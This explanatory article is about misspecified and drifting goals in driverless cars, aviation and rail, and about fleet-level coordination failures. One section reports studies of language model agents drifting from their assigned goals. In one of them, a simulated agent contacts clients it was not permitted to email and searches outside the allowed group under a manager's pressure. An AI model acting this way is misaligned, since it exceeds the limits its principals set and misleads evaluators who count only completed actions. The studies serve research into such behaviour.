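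On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles able to drive on freeways without a driver. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised only better performance in and around construction zones. In the amended version of 2 July, it specified that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Treating both possible causes was sensible for safety, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell which one mattered. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned works and to let remote assistance do more if a car got in.

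According to the amended filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, and every affected car had the new software by 29 June. Press reports put the return later. Holt (2026) reported it on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Freedom Bunker (2026) named Phoenix as the first city. The 25 June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

The remedy failed on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave that date and said a car also tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 the next day, Kelety (2026) reported for the Associated Press. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, citing their repeated entry into zones where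 construction workers and equipment were present.

The order lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. According to CBS News, this includes evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other US markets too, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company stressed that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. On 19 November, Waymo filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. At the end of November 2026, no public report indicated that California had lifted the ban.

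The published accounts of the November incursion do not mention priorities. The cars may again have failed to see the closure, or the June update may have raised its weight too little. According to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, Waymo had reportedly made its driving algorithms more aggressive to produce confident driving, which hints at a change in goals. If engineers did this by retuning the weights, the case would look much more like drift. But the report is second-hand and gives no measurement, and nothing public connects the change to the construction zones.

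### The Cruise crash

A rule that usually reduces danger can replace the intended goal and then fail in an unusual case. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it, reaching nearly 8 mph.

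The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian. The designers wanted the car to clear the lane after a side impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

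Misclassifying the impact was an ordinary model error, because the car would have stayed where it was if it had correctly detected a person underneath it. The design made that error far more harmful. Cruise wanted its cars to reduce danger after a crash and used pulling over as a proxy for that goal. The proxy works when the car is blocking traffic and nobody is near its wheels, but staying still is safer when the software cannot locate a pedestrian, even if the car holds up a street. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month and changed how they respond after a collision. The proxy was in the software before the crash, so this was a poorly specified goal combined with a perception failure, with no sign of drift.

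### An update that changed which duty came first

The school bus recall of December 2025 involved two duties Waymo had given its cars. They had to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and they had to stay stopped while a school bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. These duties rarely conflicted until Waymo issued a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.

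After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes moved off because its software classified it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo's filing with NHTSA describes this sequence and dates the first known event to 22 September. Police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour by mid-November, and no collisions occurred. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer ranked the duty to get out of the way above the duty to stay still.

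Judging by the cars' behaviour, the goal moved away from the intended one between two releases, although engineers had only meant to change a prediction method. This fits the definition of drift better than any other public case, but the change happened in a single step, and the ranking of the duties was probably wrong all along. Nobody noticed because the older prediction method had seldom triggered the conflict. The new predictions may also have been ordinary model errors, since a car behind a bus that has stopped to let children off is not impeding it.

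Developers can look for such changes by replaying the same recorded encounters with every release and comparing the cars' decisions, including in scenes the update was not meant to affect. They would also need to keep checking after the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA began asking whether the fix had worked, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

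### Experiments with language model agents

Researchers have measured drift more directly in language model agents, programs that use a model like the one behind a chatbot to carry out a long task step by step. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put such agents in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. Each agent received one goal and then a competing one that called for incompatible trades, so its trades showed which goal it was following. In some runs, the agent received messages pressing it to switch. In others, it first spent a long stretch pursuing the second goal as a means to the first. The researchers scored drift as the departure from a neutral baseline.

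Every agent tested drifted to some degree. The best, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) in the hardest setting. Further tests suggested that as an agent's record of past actions grew, the agent became more likely to continue the pattern in that record than to follow its original instruction. Firmly telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift in all the models.

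Newer models keep to their goals better under the same kind of pressure. Menon and colleagues' *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that they resist adversarial messages but often drift when they continue from the record of a weaker agent that has already drifted.

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested an AI agent under ordinary workplace pressure. He simulated a Hong Kong investment firm with 415 client records and asked the agent to email quarterly updates. In the main test, only 14 people were eligible for the updates. A simulated manager then sent six messages asking for a larger number, but never permitted the agent to contact ineligible people. When the agent's instructions stated who was eligible, it contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the instructions described the job only vaguely, it did so in 13 of 15 runs and reached up to 220 people. The paper's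 abstract gives 2 of 15 for the clear instructions, but that figure appears to come from a milder version with three messages.

The difference between 4 and 13 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it mostly concerns goals that nobody had fully specified, which is a different problem from drift. The runs with clear instructions are more relevant to drift. In all 15, the agent searched for people outside the permitted group at least once, although it usually did not email them. An evaluator who counted only completed emails would have missed most of this behaviour. The study has a single author, uses invented data and relies mainly on one model, so its exact rates may not be typical.

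These experiments apply only partly to vehicles. A language model agent is given its goal as text, and the text that follows can come to outweigh it during one long task. A conventional planner's weights stay the same throughout a trip, so an hour of heavy traffic does not change how strongly it avoids closed lanes. The experiments would apply more closely if carmakers used language models to drive. Waymo has published research on one such model, EMMA, built on Google's Gemini. But a driving model usually works from a few seconds of recent images, and nobody appears to have run an equivalent of the portfolio experiment on a car over weeks of driving.

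Two of the findings do apply to vehicle development. A model trained on another system's driving may copy that system's bad priorities, as the newer agents inherited drift. Counting only crashes can hide a problem that shows up earlier in near misses, such as when a car steers towards a closed lane and then turns back.

### Where the weights come from

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The reward's designer therefore decides how much danger the system should accept in exchange for progress. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues (2021) reviewed the rewards that researchers had used to train simulated cars. They developed eight checks for common mistakes and found flaws in nearly all the rewards.

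One check asks how often a car could crash before the reward would favour leaving it parked. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns nothing and a crash costs 1,000. If p is the chance of a crash, driving and parking are equally good when

100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 0

which gives p = 1/11. The reward would approve of a car that crashed once every 110 kilometres. To demand one crash per 800,000 kilometres, which is roughly the US rate for crashes reported to the police, the penalty would have to be about 8 million.

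Even the strictest of the published rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way would have allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times their estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. The rewards came from research systems in simulators, so the result is little evidence about cars in service then or now. But it shows how easily a penalty that looks severe can be far too small.

Designers chose small penalties because a system learns slowly when the event that matters almost never happens. They added frequent small rewards for speed or for staying in lane and adjusted them until training worked. Booth and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that experts tended to fit a reward to one learning algorithm. The experts also often judged each action by itself, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over a whole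 trip, so they specified a different task from the one they meant.

Later work has relied less on hand-written rewards to cover every part of driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues at Waymo combined imitation of human drivers with a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the most difficult simulated scenarios, this cut failures by more than 38 percent compared with imitation alone. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving model without human examples on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic. They varied the reward weights so that the model learned many driving styles, but someone must still choose one of those styles before the model drives on a road.

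Training a controller to imitate human drivers does not solve the problem of how to weight its goals either. Many drivers speed through roadworks, so a controller that learns its priorities from their behaviour may also put speed ahead of safety.

### How ACAS X weighs an alert against a collision

Aviation engineers have had to make the same kind of choice in a system that regulators approve. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory developed ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, for the FAA. For the core of the system, engineers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties, and a computer calculates the best advice in advance, without training on examples. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

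The computer divides possible encounters into a very large number of situations. Each combines the difference in height, both aircraft's climb or descent rates, the time until they pass and any advice already in force. It then solves this equation for every situation s:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s onwards, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of giving advice a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The calculation starts at the moment the aircraft pass, when they have either come too close or not, and works backwards one second at a time. Equipment on board stores the results in a table and, during an encounter, looks up the advice with the lowest expected cost.

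The collision-avoidance system assigns an enormous penalty to coming too close and a small one to an alert, with extra penalties for reversing a climb into a descent. In an example with invented numbers, two aircraft are converging and have a 20 percent chance of still converging in five seconds. An immediate alert would leave a 0.1 percent chance of a near collision. If the system waits and the aircraft keep converging, the chance is 0.6 percent with a late alert and 2 percent with none. An alert carries a penalty of 10.

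| Choice | Expected cost if a near collision costs 10,000 | Expected cost if it costs 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Wait, then alert if still converging | 0.2 × (10 + 60) = 14 | 0.2 × (10 + 300) = 62 |
| Never alert | 0.2 × 200 = 40 | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 |

The system waits when the penalty is lower and alerts at once when it is higher, but four out of five of those early alerts would have been unnecessary. Pilots who receive many nuisance alerts may start to distrust the system, and an unnecessary climb can bring a plane closer to a third aircraft. The developers therefore ran many simulated encounters and adjusted the penalties until both the collision risk and the alert rate were acceptable.

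Because the method is published, outsiders can look for mistakes. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin et al., 2015) proves mathematically the conditions under which advice is safe and compares those conditions with a version of the table. In some situations, the table's advice broke them. Aviation standards also specify the table, so an airline cannot make it less cautious because passengers dislike sudden climbs. This guards against gradual changes to the weights, but a wrong weight would be in every aircraft, and the model of how aircraft move can become outdated as traffic changes.

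### What limits an automatic train

Railways instead limit what the controller can do. On lines with automatic train operation (ATO) over the European Train Control System (ETCS), one program drives the train and another supervises it. Both are conventional automation. ATO receives the timetable and a description of the line, and works out when to accelerate, coast and brake so that the train arrives on time and uses little energy. Thameslink introduced this system on a main line through central London in 2018, with a driver in the cab.

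ETCS sets a train's speed limit according to the distance left to the end of the permitted track. Without safety margins, the limit for a train that can brake at 0.7 metres per second squared and has 500 metres left is the square root of 2 × 0.7 × 500, which is 26.5 metres per second, or 95 km/h. If a badly tuned ATO holds a late train at 110 km/h to save time, ETCS brakes the train, which jolts the passengers and makes the train even later. The train's safety doesn't depend on how much weight ATO gives to punctuality, because being late doesn't change the limit that ETCS enforces.

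Basir argues for this kind of protection in general. He tries to prove that if a system can reach an unacceptable state, no choice of objectives can guarantee that it never will, so designers should make that state unreachable. He assumes that the system keeps exploring new behaviour, which a fixed planner does much less than a learning one. His argument is also purely theoretical, with no trials to support it. ETCS provides some support for his practical advice.

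The European Train Control System (ETCS) depends on the data it receives. On 20 October 2017, trains on the Cambrian line in Wales ran without their temporary speed restrictions because a signalling computer had lost the data after a restart. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that one train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. The onboard equipment checked the train's speed correctly, but against the wrong limit. ETCS also cannot stop a train for a person on the track if the signalling does not detect them.

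Roads lack an equal safeguard mainly because nobody controls access to each stretch of lane. A signaller can reserve a section of track for one train. On a freeway, human drivers change lanes without asking anyone, and a work crew can close a lane with cones before any database records it. A separate speed limiter on a driverless car would need to recognise the same cones as the planner, and might miss them for the same reason. Braking is also a less safe fallback for a car than for a train.

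Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, calculates the smallest safe gap to the car ahead from both cars' speeds, the reaction time and assumptions about braking. A planner required to keep this gap cannot shorten it to make the trip faster. The formula covers only distance to other vehicles, so it would not prevent a car from entering an empty closed lane.

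A limit on entering closed lanes would need reliable information about closures from outside the car. This is feasible for planned works. In Phoenix, for example, road authorities knew the place and time in advance, and an operator could have removed the lane from its cars' maps. In an emergency, the crew would need a way to announce the closure as they put out the cones, perhaps with a radio beacon. Until crews carry such equipment, the car has to recognise the cones itself, and whether it enters the lane still depends on how much weight its planner gives to a possible closure.

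## When many controllers each optimise for themselves

The cars that entered closed lanes may have had the wrong priorities, but a transport network can also fail when every controller in it has the right ones. In local optimisation, each controller chooses what is best for its own vehicle and ignores the effect on everyone else. No goal drifts, but the separate goals don't add up to the goal of the network. Comparing one planner's weights across releases or testing a single car wouldn't reveal the problem, because the harm appears only when many cars make the same sensible choice.

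### How a new road can slow every driver

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make every trip longer. In the usual textbook example, 4,000 drivers travel between two towns each morning. The northern route begins with a narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and ends with a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has a wide road first and a narrow one second. Drivers split evenly between the routes, because anyone on the busier one would save time by switching. Each narrow road carries 2,000 drivers and takes 20 minutes, so every trip takes 65 minutes.

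The council then opens a short link between the two narrow roads that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it covers both narrow roads in 40 minutes, and others soon follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 on a wide road, so everyone ends up using both narrow roads and every trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route would need 85 minutes, so nobody goes back. The link adds a total of 1,000 hours to the drivers' trips each morning, although each driver has chosen the fastest route available.

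In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if the time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic, drivers who each choose their own fastest route spend at most a third more time in total than they would under the best possible plan. Real roads slow down much more steeply once they are nearly full, so this limit doesn't apply to a city at rush hour.

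### Navigation apps and side streets

A navigation app plans each driver's route separately. In *When Accidents Become Design Choices*, Lorente Martínez argues that such apps treat the rest of the traffic as fixed, even though their advice helps to create it. If a main road is jammed, the app may send drivers through residential streets and back onto the main road further along. He argues that adding these new routes to a network already close to jamming brings about Braess's paradox.

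A side street makes everyone slower only if it draws drivers onto stretches that are already sensitive to extra traffic, as the link did in the example. Otherwise it adds capacity. Lorente Martínez also says that cases of traffic improving after a road is removed are very common, and cites the Cheonggyecheon project in Seoul. These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because some drivers may have switched to public transport or given up the trip.

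Fifteen extra minutes on a commute are a nuisance, but slower traffic becomes dangerous when it delays an ambulance or an evacuation, when a queue reaches back to where drivers arrive at full speed, or when it pushes cars onto streets where people walk and children play. Lorente Martínez describes an experiment by Aya Kojima and colleagues (2015), which found that some navigation systems encourage drivers to cut through narrow streets, which puts pedestrians at higher risk. In December 2017, Los Angeles police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps near a wildfire, because the apps were directing them to streets that were empty only because residents had fled.

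### Why a small slowdown grows along a line of cars

Cars in a single lane can also make traffic worse for each other. If the first car slows a little, the second reacts slightly late and has to slow a little more to restore its gap, and so on down the line. A line of cars is string stable if such a disturbance does not grow as it passes back. Engineers express this with a function G, which compares the follower's swings in speed with the leader's at each frequency ω. The line is string stable if

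|G(jω)| ≤ 1 for every ω > 0

where j is the square root of −1 and the bars mean the size of the ratio. Adaptive cruise control, the driver assistance feature that keeps a set gap to the car ahead, often follows a rule similar to this one:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − s₀ − h × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here s₀ is the gap at standstill, h is the time gap in seconds, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts. For this rule, the condition reduces to k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2. With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.5, the time gap must be at least 1.7 seconds. At 1.2 seconds, a speed swing that repeats every 40 seconds grows by about 3 percent at each car. A swing of 5 km/h reaches nearly 10 km/h after 20 cars and 25 km/h after 50. Real systems also react with a delay, which makes the problem worse.

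Commercial adaptive cruise control systems have done badly in field tests, all of which involved conventional automation. Milanés and Shladover (2014) equipped four production cars with a commercial system and found that a line of them amplified changes in speed. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2021), Gunter and colleagues tested seven models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and found that all seven were string unstable. Ciuffo and colleagues (2021) got a similar result with ten cars in Europe. Manufacturers had designed these systems for the comfort and safety of each car's occupants. A driver near the front of the line would notice nothing wrong, but drivers further back may have to brake hard for no visible reason.

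Automated cars can also smooth traffic. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a 230-metre circle at a steady speed, and a stop-and-go wave formed without any obstacle. Stern and colleagues (2018) repeated this in Arizona with more than 20 cars, one of which could drive under computer control. When that car held a steady average speed and let the gap to the car ahead vary, the wave died down. Hard braking fell from about nine events per car per kilometre to at most 2.5, and fuel use fell by up to 40 percent.

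The largest road test of this idea took place in November 2022, when the CIRCLES research consortium drove 100 cars with modified cruise control in the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Some of the cars' control software was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The researchers' analysis suggested that traffic near the controlled cars used about 15 to 20 percent less fuel. This is weaker evidence than the Arizona result, because traffic on an open road differs from day to day and the researchers could not repeat the same morning without the 100 cars.

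### The San Francisco power cut

A clear case of local optimisation in a driverless fleet occurred on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote assistance staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. This is reasonable for a single car, because a short wait does little harm and a collision could kill someone. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

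In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with dark signals. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, gives the dispatch centre's view. The timeline below combines the two filings.

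| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other crews in |
| 15:00 | Waymo begins to call some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise sharply |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
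| 17:43 | A dispatcher reports a Waymo car blocking a street near another fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars |

City dispatchers, like the cars, had to wait for Waymo to respond. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold, according to SFMTA. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had already struggled to get an effective response from the same hotline that June. On the Monday after the power cut, Mayor Daniel Lurie said that Waymo had responded well once the city told it about the problems, but needed to be more proactive (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

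Waymo at first refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars resumed driving on their own after more than 96 percent of these stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and the same car could stop several times.

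The stop count overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes ordinary traffic delays and cars stuck behind other stationary vehicles. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six all day on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. These figures probably understate the harm, because staff were too busy to record everything. The city says it cannot fully separate the effects of the power cut from those of the cars.

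Waymo also stresses that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This shows that most cars recognised a dark signal correctly, but not what happened when many of them sent requests about the same one at once. A more confident model would have sent fewer requests, so accuracy did matter. But each request was a correct response to uncertainty, and the hazard was a few hundred metres of blocked street, which no individual car's software had taken into account. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, likewise told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

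### How the queue grew

An example with invented numbers shows why the trouble could start suddenly after hours of normal driving. Suppose 400 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes, which makes 80 crossings a minute, and ten remote staff each answer one request a minute. If cars request help at one signal in 20, staff receive four requests a minute and answer each at once, so each request delays a car by about a minute. If darkness or heavier traffic makes cars request help at one signal in four, staff receive 20 requests a minute and can answer only ten. After ten minutes, about 80 cars are waiting. Because waiting cars make no new requests, the queue levels off at 200 cars, half the fleet, and each car then waits about 20 minutes.

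The order in which Waymo answers its cars' requests also matters, because an answer is useless to a car stuck behind another that is still waiting for one. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. Smith suggested that Waymo might treat each car independently and sort the requests badly, though he called this speculation.

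### Other fleets that stopped

Police in Wuhan, China, said a "system malfunction" stopped more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis on the evening of 31 March 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries.

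*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered their lowest-risk response of stopping on the spot. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. If this is right, the Wuhan failure combined a shared fault with local optimisation, since stopping may be the safest response for one car that loses its connection but not for a hundred on the same road. Baidu had not commented on the cause when Chinese authorities suspended new licences for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that the authorisations were back in force by late July.

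A smaller stoppage followed in San Francisco on 4 July, when about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in holiday gridlock and some ran out of battery (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). Other drivers were stuck too, but a car with a flat battery still blocks the road after the traffic clears.

### Safe trains that cannot move

Trains can block each other until none can move, even when every train is safe. This can happen with human dispatchers or conventional software. Suppose a single-track line lets trains pass each other only at two stations, B and C, which have two tracks each. Two eastbound trains approach B, and two westbound trains approach C. A dispatcher who looks at one train at a time moves each as far forward as it can go, so the eastbound trains fill B and the westbound trains fill C. No train can now leave, because the station ahead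 has no free track.

The signalling has worked correctly. It shows red to all four trains because a green would send one into an occupied track. Someone has to reverse a train to break the deadlock, which is slow and may be impossible if others have closed up behind it. The dispatcher could have avoided the deadlock by holding the second eastbound train further back, making it late so that the others could move. One westbound train could then have moved into B, and the first eastbound train could have taken its place at C.

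The same problem affects learning systems. In the Flatland competition, which European railway companies helped to set up, entrants write software to run many trains across a simulated network. *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning* (Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the planner that won the 2020 round, beating the entries that used reinforcement learning. It planned the trains' paths jointly and fixed the order in which trains passed through shared track. The simulation is far simpler than a real railway, but it isolates the difficulty of coordination because the software never has to recognise anything.

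### Avoiding one aircraft and meeting another

In the air, a manoeuvre that resolves one conflict can cause another. Suppose two airliners are converging at the same height while a third flies 1,000 feet above them. TCAS, which is conventional automation, tells one to climb and the other to descend. A climb of 1,500 feet per minute for 25 seconds raises the first aircraft by 625 feet and leaves it only 375 feet below the third. TCAS can account for several aircraft and change its advice, but the pilots of the climbing aircraft now have traffic above and below them.

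Researchers who studied "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, called this the domino effect. They measured it by dividing the number of conflicts with avoiding manoeuvres by the number without them, then subtracting one. If each manoeuvre causes r new conflicts on average, 100 original conflicts become 100/(1 − r) in total, which is 125 if r is 0.2 and 200 if r is 0.5. As r approaches 1, the total grows without limit. Manoeuvres sometimes prevent a later conflict by luck, so r can be close to zero in quiet airspace, but it rises as traffic increases. Air traffic controllers keep r low by spacing airliners well in advance. Large numbers of delivery drones that each avoided the nearest obstacle would lack that spacing unless somebody planned their routes together.

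### What the remedies cost

Central coordination works best where one body already controls every movement, as on a railway. On the road, it requires some people to accept a worse trip. In the Braess example, a planner who could assign routes would send 500 drivers over the link and split the other 3,500 between the old routes. The 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and everyone else in 67.5, for an average of 64.7. Closing the link would give everyone a 65-minute trip, with no need for a planner and no dispute over who gets to use the link. Central coordination also creates a new way for all the vehicles to fail at once. If the cars in Wuhan did stop because they lost contact with the servers, they depended too heavily on those servers. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to cope without remote help, according to 凤凰网.

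A designer can instead leave the decisions with each controller and change what it optimises for. If the link had a toll that drivers considered equal to 22.5 minutes of travel, they would split between the routes as the planner would have split them, because the link would then be no better than the old routes. For navigation apps, Lorente Martínez favours a compromise that limits each driver's gain according to the harm it does to the network. But he says companies resist mainly because users want the fastest route and would switch to a rival if an app offered a slower one. The change therefore works only if all the apps make it.

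A robotaxi company is in a better position, because it controls hundreds of cars and its passengers don't choose the route. *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (Gilbert, 2021) proposes that fleets should monitor their wider effects and use them as optimisation targets. A company could add a penalty for blocking a bus or ambulance to the weighted sum its planners already use, but if the penalty is too high, a car might drive through a junction when it ought to wait.

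A limit on simultaneous requests would directly address the San Francisco problem. In the invented queue, once 20 cars are waiting, the operator could require any other car to pull over before it reaches a dark signal, or to cross without sending a request. Pulling over needs a free kerb, which may be scarce in a gridlocked city. Crossing without a request removes the check when conditions are most unusual. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It set up an alert for a sudden rise in them and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer. This adds a new shared input. If a district were marked by mistake, every car in it would become less cautious at once.

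Extra staff would also shorten the queue, but most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. It also declined to commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages into its software, an issue that California's rules on emergency areas now touch on.

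Cruise control has easier remedies, but they take up road space or need new equipment. Lengthening the time gap from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds makes the line in the earlier example stable. It also cuts a lane's capacity at 100 km/h from about 2,480 cars an hour to about 1,840, allowing 7 metres for each car and its standstill gap. Radio links between cars can avoid this loss, because each car receives a signal as soon as the one ahead brakes. When Milanés and Shladover added these links to their four cars, the line became stable at short gaps. A car gets no benefit if the one ahead has no radio, so the first buyers pay for equipment that helps them very little.

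## How one traffic rule comes to mean different things

A lane's capacity and the stability of its traffic depend on the gap between cars, but traffic law seldom gives this gap as a number. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to keep a distance that is "generally" large enough for them to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. People can follow this rule without working out a distance, but a carmaker has to put one into software, and two carmakers can read the same sentence and choose different distances. They can't avoid the choice, because United Nations rules for automated lane keeping require such a system to obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in.

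### From a statute to a braking command

A traffic rule changes form several times before it affects how a car drives. Lawyers decide what the statute requires, engineers turn that reading into requirements, and programmers write a condition that a computer can check. Perception software then detects the objects that the condition refers to, and the planner acts on the result. The table shows the German distance rule at each step.

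| Step | The distance rule at this step | How the meaning can shift |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Keep far enough back, "generally", to stop behind a vehicle that brakes suddenly | Lawyers disagree about which situations "generally" leaves out |
| Engineering reading | The gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances | Engineers leave out rain or worn tyres |
| Formal condition | Gap ≥ d metres | Each company chooses its own numbers to calculate d |
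| Detected objects | The nearest vehicle ahead in the lane, and its speed | The detector's idea of a vehicle is narrower than the law's |
| Action | Slow down until the gap is large enough | Companies differ on how quickly the car must restore a gap after another car cuts in |

A shift in a rule's meaning is different from misperception. A car misperceives when it reads the road incorrectly, for example because glare hides a stop sign. If it reads the road correctly but still does something that the police, a court or another vehicle would classify as a breach, it is applying a different rule. Investigators can separate the two by giving the planner a perfect description of the scene in a simulator. If the breach disappears, the car misperceived the scene. If it remains, the software either contains a different rule or gives the right rule too little weight, which is the problem of shifted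 goals.

Definitions can blur this line. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center give an example in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). An engineer trains a detector on ordinary wheeled vehicles, while the lawyer's idea of a vehicle is broader. The car may then behave unlawfully near rail vehicles, for instance by driving too close behind a tram. The detector meets its specification even though the fault looks like poor vision, and it would pass any test whose photographs followed the engineer's definition. The simulator test would also miss the fault if the engineers described the scene in their own terms. The mistake is easy to make because German law defines a "motor vehicle" as one that is not bound to rails.

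Westhofen and colleagues call this the congruence problem. If C(s) is the set of things that a term s refers to, the lawyer and the system agree when

C_lawyer(s) = C_system(s) for every term s that they share

In the tram example, the lawyer's set for "vehicle" contains trams and the system's set does not.

The same researchers worked with a carmaker and a law firm to formalise the German rules for motorway driving. They found more than 160 relevant rules and turned 111 of them into logical conditions, which needed over 600 terms. They could fully define the terms in 62 percent of these 111 rules, while each of the others contained at least one term they could define only partly. The 62 percent figure is probably close to the best case, since motorways have no trams, crossings or junctions. The team assumed that a car's sensors could recognise about half of the terms directly. It tested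 only 26 rules in simulation.

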